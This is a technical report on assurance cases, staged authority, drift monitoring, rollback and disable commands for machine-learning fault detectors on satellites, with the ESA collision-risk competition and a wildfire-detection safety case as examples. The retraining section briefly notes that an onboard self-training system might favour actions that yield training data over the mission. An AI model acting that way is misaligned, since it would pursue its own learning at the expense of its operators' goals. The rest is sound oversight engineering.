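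A good forecast of the final risk would let operators skip many needless manoeuvres without waiting until the last moment. In October 2019, ESA released data for a two-month public competition to test whether machine learning could make such forecasts. The dataset contained 199,082 messages about 15,321 close approaches from 2015 to 2019. Only 515 of the approaches had a final risk of at least 1 in a million, the competition's definition of high risk, and only 30 reached 1 in 10,000.

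Competitors received the messages sent at least two days before closest approach and had to predict the risk in the last message, sent less than a day before. The score was

$$L=\frac{\text{MSE}_{HR}}{F_2}$$

and lower was better. The top part is the mean squared error for high-risk events, measured in powers of ten, so a prediction that is wrong by a factor of ten adds 1. $F_2$ combines precision and recall in the same way as the F0.5 score but gives recall more weight, because a missed collision is much worse than a needless manoeuvre.

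The simplest serious forecast is to repeat the latest known risk. Only 12 of 97 teams beat it.

| Method | Error on high-risk events | $F_2$ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat the latest risk | 0.513 | 0.739 | 0.694 |
| First place | 0.407 | 0.733 | 0.556 |
| Second place | 0.437 | 0.765 | 0.571 |

The winning score was 20% better than the baseline, but the winner was slightly worse at separating high-risk events from the rest. The winner used a list of hand-written rules, not a trained model. One rule raised the risk to 1 in 100,000 whenever it was between about 1 in 20 million and 1 in 2.5 million. This suited the test set, where 7% of events were high-risk, compared with 2% of all the events that met the same selection criteria. The winners and some other teams also admitted using trial and error with the scoring system to find which test events were high-risk.

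Uriot and colleagues later repeated the comparison on 505 random divisions of the data with a realistic share of high-risk events. Predicting that the risk would stay at its latest value had an average $F_2$ of 0.600. The winning method scored 0.516, or 14% worse, and a simple learned model scored 0.607, about 1.3% better. Uriot and colleagues report that the simple model's gain is statistically significant, and they consider even a 1% gain potentially transformative for such valuable satellites. But the 505 tests aren't independent, because they all reuse the same 216 high-risk events, so the gain is less certain than the significance test suggests.

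The data also limit what any entry could show. ESA removed events that had already required an avoidance manoeuvre, so some of the most important decisions are missing. Models had to predict the last calculated collision probability, not whether the objects collided, so even a perfect prediction would reproduce any errors from the tracking data. The top ten teams all missed the same 11 of the 150 high-risk test events. In those 11, the risk jumped late and the measurements were especially uncertain.

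Two follow-ups responded to these problems. *Towards Automated Satellite Conjunction Management with Bayesian Deep Learning* (2020) trained a neural network on ESA's data to give an uncertainty with each prediction, and *Spacecraft Collision Risk Assessment with Probabilistic Programming* (2020) proposed generating artificial messages to make up for the lack of public data. *A Markov Decision Process Framework for Early Maneuver Decisions* (2025) treated the choice between moving early and waiting as a problem of minimising fuel use, and tested its solution on past messages.

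In September 2026, Tok and colleagues published a neural network that predicts the collision probability in the next message, using data from a Turkish space research institute. It correctly classified 130 of 153 risky samples and 834 of 886 others, for a recall of 85% and a precision of 71%. These results aren't comparable with those from ESA's competition, because the next message is usually easier to predict than the final one. ESA's experience suggests measuring how much such a model improves on a baseline that repeats the current probability for the same samples.

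### What carries over to fault detection

The absence of collisions is weak evidence that an avoidance system works. Starlink made 207,152 manoeuvres in six months. If the collision risk before each one had been exactly 3 in 10 million, a fleet that ignored every warning would have had 0.06 collisions on average and a 94% chance of having none. Many of the real probabilities were presumably higher, but the filing doesn't give them. Wheel faults are much more common than collisions. The invented fleet has ten a year, and engineers eventually find out about most of them.

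Engineers can test the physical model used for collision avoidance one part at a time. After each close approach, they can compare the objects' measured positions with the predictions. If the stated uncertainties are right, about 39% of the errors should fall within one $\sigma$ and 86% within two, so engineers can use thousands of harmless passes to check whether the stated uncertainties are too small. There is no equivalent model for converting a reaction wheel detector's anomaly score into the probability that the wheel will seize, so the operator has to estimate that probability from scarce examples of failure.

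An avoidance manoeuvre is also easier to check in advance than a wheel switch, because software can calculate the collision risk on the new path before the satellite moves. The independent checks on a wheel switch can confirm that the battery is charged and no burn is under way, but not that the spare wheel will start. A Starlink satellite also performs dozens of avoidance manoeuvres a year, so a bad thruster setting is likely to show up quickly, whereas the whole invented fleet switches wheels about eight times a year.

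Detectors that raise their threshold on noisy channels, as Telemanom does, have a problem similar to probability dilution. If the noise in wheel 2's current reading is 0.02 amperes, the extra 0.1 amperes from a worn bearing is five times the noise and easy to detect. If the sensor deteriorates and the noise grows to 0.1 amperes, the same fault is no larger than the noise, and the detector reports a healthy wheel. The operator should have the detector report separately when the telemetry is too poor to judge, so that engineers don't assume the wheel is working.

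## Approving automatic responses and withdrawing approval

The wheel detector's operator now has results from recorded telemetry, a simulator, a safety cage, 44 days of shadow mode and a test of the reviewers, but none of these alone justifies an automatic response. An assurance case combines them into a structured argument that a system is acceptable for a stated use, with evidence for each claim. When the argument is about preventing harm, engineers often call it a safety case.

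### An assurance case for the wheel switch

Each automatic response needs its own case for approval, because the error limits differ between responses. For the wheel switch, the main claim could be that letting an alarm start the switch without human approval prevents more loss of service than it causes, and that an unnecessary switch doesn't endanger the satellite.

The claim applies only under stated conditions. In this example, the satellite must have four working wheels and be less than three years old. It must run the same detector version, threshold and confirmation rule as in the shadow trial. Its wheels must turn at speeds that the training data covered, and the next ground contact must never be more than 90 minutes away.

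The operator also needs a limit on needless switches, and sets it at 0.1 per satellite-year. This is much stricter than the break-even formula, which would allow nearly seven because each needless switch wastes only 0.1 days. The operator chose the stricter limit because the formula leaves out the time the satellite spends without a spare and the chance that wheel 2 won't restart. The table assumes that engineers have also forced ten switches on five satellites in orbit, and that all ten worked.

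| Part | Sub-claim | Evidence | Doubt left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector | It finds enough worn bearings by minute 35 | Replayed telemetry, simulated friction faults, one real failure caught in the shadow trial | One catch supports a recall of only 5%, and no wheel in the trial was old |
| Response | The spare takes over in time and the satellite keeps pointing | 100 closed-loop runs, ten forced switches in orbit | Ten successes support a success rate of only 74% |
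| Safety cage | Needless switches stay below 0.1 per satellite-year | Model checking, one possible needless switch in 60 satellite-years | A brief rise in friction can fool both the detector and the friction test |
| Review | Engineers reverse a needless switch at the next contact | Planted cases, reversals practised in orbit | One bad update could produce hundreds of cases at once |

A recall of 5% is low but enough for the wheel switch, which breaks even at a recall of about 1% when the false-alarm rate is set to the trial's upper bound. The cage's evidence also meets its limit, since one needless switch in 60 satellite-years gives an upper bound of 0.08 needless switches per satellite-year.

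The other doubts limit the approval. The case covers only up to three years because nobody has tested the detector on old wheels. An error could affect the whole fleet, which is a reason to start with five satellites.

An assurance case can also be convincing when its main claim is false. The team seeking approval usually writes the claim and chooses the evidence, so it may overlook results that contradict the claim. The operator can ask engineers from outside the team to try to refute each sub-claim, and write down before testing which results would lead the operator to reject the case.

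### AMLAS and the fire-detection satellites

The University of York's *Autonomous Capabilities and Trusted Intelligent Operations iN Space (ACTIONS)* describes a project to detect wildfires from orbit. Eight small satellites would photograph the ground, and an onboard neural network would check the images for fires and send a short text alert. Thirty alerts take 0.12 seconds to transmit, compared with about eight minutes for 30 full images.

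Hawkins, Picardi and colleagues believe their 2023 paper, *Creating a Safety Assurance Case for a Machine Learned Satellite-Based Wildfire Detection*, presents the first fully developed safety case for a machine-learned component. They argue that the usual software methods don't work for such components. Those methods assume that developers break requirements down until they reach the code, that people can understand the result, and that standard measures of test coverage show when testing is sufficient.

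The team instead followed AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), a method developed at York. Each of its six stages produces part of the argument.

| AMLAS stage | What the ACTIONS team did |
|---|---|
| Scoping | Named two hazards, a missed fire and a false alert, and listed the safety requirements for the whole system |
| Requirements | Turned "within 200 metres of the fire" into "less than six pixels", and listed the land types, fire sizes and cloud levels to cover |
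| Data | Required data that were relevant, complete, accurate and balanced, and kept development and verification data separate |
| Learning | Trained and compared models, and recorded the reasons for each choice |
| Verification | Had people from another organisation choose difficult images and test the model on them |
| Deployment | Ran the component on hardware with simulated passes over Oregon |

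AMLAS covers only the learned component. For example, the requirement to report a fire within three hours depends mainly on how often a satellite passes overhead, so the team left it to the safety case for the whole system. For the wheel detector, AMLAS could support the first row of the earlier table, but the operator would need other methods for the response, cage and review.

The independent verification found problems that the developers' own test had not. In the developers' test, the network missed fires in eight of 1,000 image tiles and raised no false alerts. Hawkins and colleagues report that it found 99.2% of fires, but that is correct only if every tile contained one. The independent team then tried images from the Tokyo area, and every urban image failed because of many false detections. One other image also failed, for reasons the team was still investigating.

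The original requirements included urban land, but Hawkins and colleagues recorded it as a limitation of use, which is reasonable as long as something enforces the limitation. A fire service could ignore alerts from cities, but a satellite acting by itself would need an onboard rule, like the wheel cage's block on switches at unfamiliar wheel speeds.

The deployment results are less convincing because the team had no reliable record of which fires were burning when the satellite took the images. Instead, the team inspected 921 detections by eye and judged the ambiguous ones in three ways.

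| Judgement of ambiguous cases | Missed fires | False alerts | False alerts as a share of 921 detections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generous | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| Moderate | 4 | 27 | 2.9% |
| Strict | 7 | 96 | 10.4% |

The requirement allowed 52 false alerts a month. Hawkins and colleagues conclude that the component met it under the first two judgements and missed it marginally under the strict one, but the strict count of 96 is nearly twice the limit. The counts also come from simulated passes, so comparing them with a monthly limit requires knowing how many passes a month would include. The limit is also generous, because it is the average for a NASA fire service across the whole United States, where about 1% of that service's detections are false, and the team applied it to Oregon alone.

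The component seems more likely to meet the requirement to find 95% of fires, because it missed fewer than 1% even under the strict judgement. The false-alert result mainly shows why an operator should set its rules for ambiguous alarms before the test. The component had not flown when the paper appeared, and its alerts would go to people who decide how to respond. The case therefore supports using a detector to advise people, but an automatic response would need more evidence.

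### Stages of authority

ECSS borrows three levels of autonomy from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA). At level 1 the software assists people, at level 2 it works with them, and at level 3 it acts more independently. *Evaluation of an assurance framework for naval electro-optic-based machine learning applications* (Murali, 2026) outlines a naval project that also uses AMLAS and requires stronger assurance as people's role shrinks.

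Three levels are too few for the wheel detector because they don't separate a reversible action from one that uses up propellant. The five stages below make that distinction, and their figures are illustrative.

| Stage | Evidence needed to enter | Event that sends the system back |
|---|---|---|
| Advice only | Good results on recorded telemetry; few enough alarms for engineers to examine each one | More than 20 unexplained alarms in a month (back to shadow mode) |
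| Approval required | Response tested on the simulator and flight-like hardware; reviewers tested with planted cases | Reviewers approve more than a third of planted false alarms |
| Veto possible | In every rehearsal, the alarm reaches somebody with time to investigate | A veto period ends before anybody has looked at the alarm |
| Automatic for reversible actions | Needless responses below the limit in shadow mode; cage verified; reversal tested in orbit | The satellite stops the wrong wheel, or engineers can't reverse a switch |
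| Automatic for costly actions | A stricter limit met across eclipse seasons and software updates; no cheaper response would work in time | Any needless response, until engineers have explained it |

A detector doesn't have to pass through every stage. Operators can't veto a response in time if the fault does its damage between contacts, so the wheel switch can go from approval straight to automatic action if the evidence supports it. After a serious event on several satellites, the operator should return the detector to advice only across the whole fleet, whatever stage it had reached.

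### Decisions for the four responses

| Response | Decision | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Alert the ground | Advice only, on all 500 satellites | About 34 alarms a year is a manageable workload |
| Switch to spare wheel | Automatic, on five satellites first | Engineers can reverse it, and the shadow trial met the limit |
| Safe mode | Approval required | Only simulations suggest that it is safe, and the wheel switch achieves nearly the same |
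| Thruster control | Approval required | The evidence does not meet the limit, and the propellant is lost for good |

Whether to approve automatic safe mode is the hardest decision. With the cage in place, it would gain about 335 days of service a year, almost the same as the wheel switch. That estimate assumes that a needless safe mode only interrupts the mission, and Hitomi and Mars Global Surveyor are reasons to doubt that assumption. An engineer's approval would come too late for a wheel that seizes in 40 minutes, but the conventional rules can still start safe mode by themselves. Withholding this authority from the detector therefore has little downside.

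The limit for thruster control is 0.034 needless responses per satellite-year once the calculation includes the real faults that the cage blocks. The shadow trial's upper bound of 0.08 is more than twice that. A new trial could meet the limit by running for 65 days with no needless responses, or 103 days with one. Even then, the operator would have little reason to let the detector fire thrusters when switching wheels prevents the same loss. Thruster control remains available, with approval, for slow faults on satellites that have no spare wheel left.

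The operator should keep automatic responses enabled on the five satellites through at least one eclipse season before extending them to 100 satellites and then to all 500. Engineers need to keep forcing switches during this period because real alarms on five satellites are rare.

### Where the standards stand

No finished space standard yet covers approving automatic responses or withdrawing that approval. The ECSS machine-learning handbook of November 2024 is guidance, and ECSS leaves each project to define its own standards for AI.

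ECSS plans a binding standard, ECSS-E-ST-40-02C, on engineering and verifying machine-learning software. It was on ECSS's charts by October 2024 and was still listed as "in production or planned" a year later (ECSS, 2025). There appears to have been no public notice of a review or publication since. ECSS also planned to introduce a simplified edition of its whole system of standards in early 2026, so a contract should name the edition it uses.

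ESA is funding a project with KP Labs and Airbus Defence and Space that could help fill the gap. The partners want to write a verification plan, build software to carry it out, and try it on three uses of machine learning: telemetry anomaly detection, camera-based navigation and Earth observation. They present the work as a step towards extending the handbook and establishing an industry-wide standard. The project's public description does not include results yet.

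NASA is in a similar position on qualification. ECSS calls the agency quite advanced in its use of AI, citing the Perseverance rover, but in 2024 it knew of no finished AI standard at any space agency. The general requirements in NASA's draft fault management handbook still make as much sense for a learned detector as for a fixed limit.

The space sector also draws on aviation. The ECSS handbook includes an assurance life cycle for airborne machine learning from a joint committee of the standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE. That committee is now writing a full standard, ED-324/ARP6983. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments on a draft in August 2025, when the target for publication was June 2026 (SAE International and EUROCAE, 2025). EUROCAE's *WG-114* still lists the standard as a draft and gives a new target of 31 December 2026, with supporting documents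 on use cases and reinforcement learning due six months later.

EASA's rules are unfinished too. According to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, the agency proposed its first AI regulations in November 2025, for systems that assist people or cooperate with them, and as of September 2026 it had not responded to the public comments. Its latest concept paper, from June 2026, extends the guidance to level 3. A satellite operator can borrow methods from these documents, but the customer and supplier still have to agree on what counts as enough evidence, and a written assurance case gives them a specific document to work from.

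### Noticing that the detector has got worse

Approval is based on the satellite and software as they were during the tests. ECSS describes two ways a validated system can get worse. In behaviour drift, the right response to the same data changes. For example, a satellite that has used its spare wheel should no longer react to an alarm by switching wheels. In data drift, the data move away from what the tests covered. If ageing lubricant raises the current of healthy wheels from 0.40 to 0.45 amperes over five years, those wheels come closer to causing a false alarm.

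Engineers can look for data drift without downloading all the data. The satellite could count how many readings from each of the detector's 12 channels fall into each of ten ranges, and send the totals once a day. At four bytes per total, that is 480 bytes a day. ECSS also recommends recording processor and memory load, invalid outputs, and how close the outputs come to the safety cage's limits.

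The operator also needs to set how many needless switches should prompt an investigation of the detector. The checks on the detector's output should let through about 1.3 a year across the fleet. Four or more in a year would happen by chance about 4% of the time, so four is a sensible trigger. But if the rate quadrupled, the fleet would have only a 76% chance of reaching four within a year.

Counting all false alarms, including those the cage blocks, reveals a change in the detector much faster. The fleet normally has 2.2 false alarms a month and would have six or more by chance in about one month in 40. If the rate quadrupled, there would be an 87% chance of six or more in a single month. The cage should therefore keep a record of the alarms it blocks, because they are the best early sign that the detector has changed.

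A fall in recall is harder to notice because the fleet has only ten real wheel faults a year. Every month, the test team can add simulated bearing faults to recent telemetry and check whether the detector still finds them by minute 35. This tests the detector on ageing wheels, although the simulated faults may become less realistic as the wheels age.

A new operating mode requires a decision about the detector's authority before the mode begins. If a new imaging mode spins the wheels faster than the assurance case covers, for example, the detector should have no authority in that mode until it has run there in shadow mode. Changes elsewhere on the satellite can also invalidate the case. Hitomi's safe mode became unsafe when engineers loaded new thruster settings, so an assurance case that cited it as a backup would have become wrong.

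### Retraining and rollback

Retraining can correct for drift, but ECSS advises against doing it on board except with fairly simple models. Training needs a special computing environment, and engineers would have to download large amounts of data to judge the result. A system that trains itself may begin to prioritise actions that produce useful training data over actions that serve the mission. ECSS recommends sending the new data to the ground, reduced if necessary, and retraining there.

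Each new version needs regression tests, which check that a change hasn't broken something that worked before. The team replays the old recordings, the simulated faults and every past alarm, and repeats the timing tests on flight-like hardware. A higher overall score isn't enough to approve the new version. It might find 27 of 30 simulated faults where the old one found 25, but miss two that the old one caught. If both are fast bearing failures, the old version may be the better choice for triggering a wheel switch.

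Each new version also needs its own shadow trial. The fleet must go 22 days without a needless switch to show again that the rate is below 0.1 per satellite-year. With monthly retraining, each version could act for only about a week before the next replaced it. Thruster control needs 65 days, so each version would be replaced before its trial ended. It makes more sense to keep the version that can act unchanged for a year and have a second version, retrained monthly, send alerts to engineers.

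ECSS recommends keeping the original model and stable earlier versions, along with a secure way to upload new ones. If the previous version is kept on board, the operator can roll back to it with one telecommand when the new one performs badly. The previous version must still be compatible with the rest of the satellite. For example, if an update has changed the current readings from amperes to milliamperes, the old detector would flag every wheel, so the operator has to restore both the old detector and the old units, or neither.

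ECSS also describes blue-green deployment, where software sends each case to whichever version handles that kind of case better. The fleet could use the old detector during eclipses and the new one in sunlight. This might improve accuracy, but the combination would need its own tests, particularly of the switch from one version to the other.

### A command that disables the response

The operator needs a single telecommand that stops the detector from triggering responses and leaves the conventional FDIR running, as Deep Space 1 had for Remote Agent. Engineers should test the command in orbit by sending it, forcing a detector alarm and checking that no automatic response starts. They should then restart the onboard computer and force another alarm, because a setting stored only in temporary memory could return to "on".

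The command may also arrive mid-switch, while the spare wheel is spinning up. Stopping everything then could leave the satellite with too few working wheels. The cage should complete the switch or return to wheel 2, and reject any new alarm after that.

The main weakness of a disable command is that it can arrive too late. A satellite that has just left a ground station's view won't receive it for another 90 minutes. If a bad update made the whole fleet switch reaction wheels within an hour, most satellites would switch before the command reached them. Installing each update on five satellites and waiting several days before installing it on the rest protects better against such an error.

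The operator could also make the detector's authority to trigger responses expire unless ground controllers renew it. A satellite that lost contact would then eventually stop acting on the detector's alarms, even though it might need automatic protection most when nobody can reach it. A 30-day expiry period would outlast most communication problems, and the conventional rules could still start safe mode after the authority expired.
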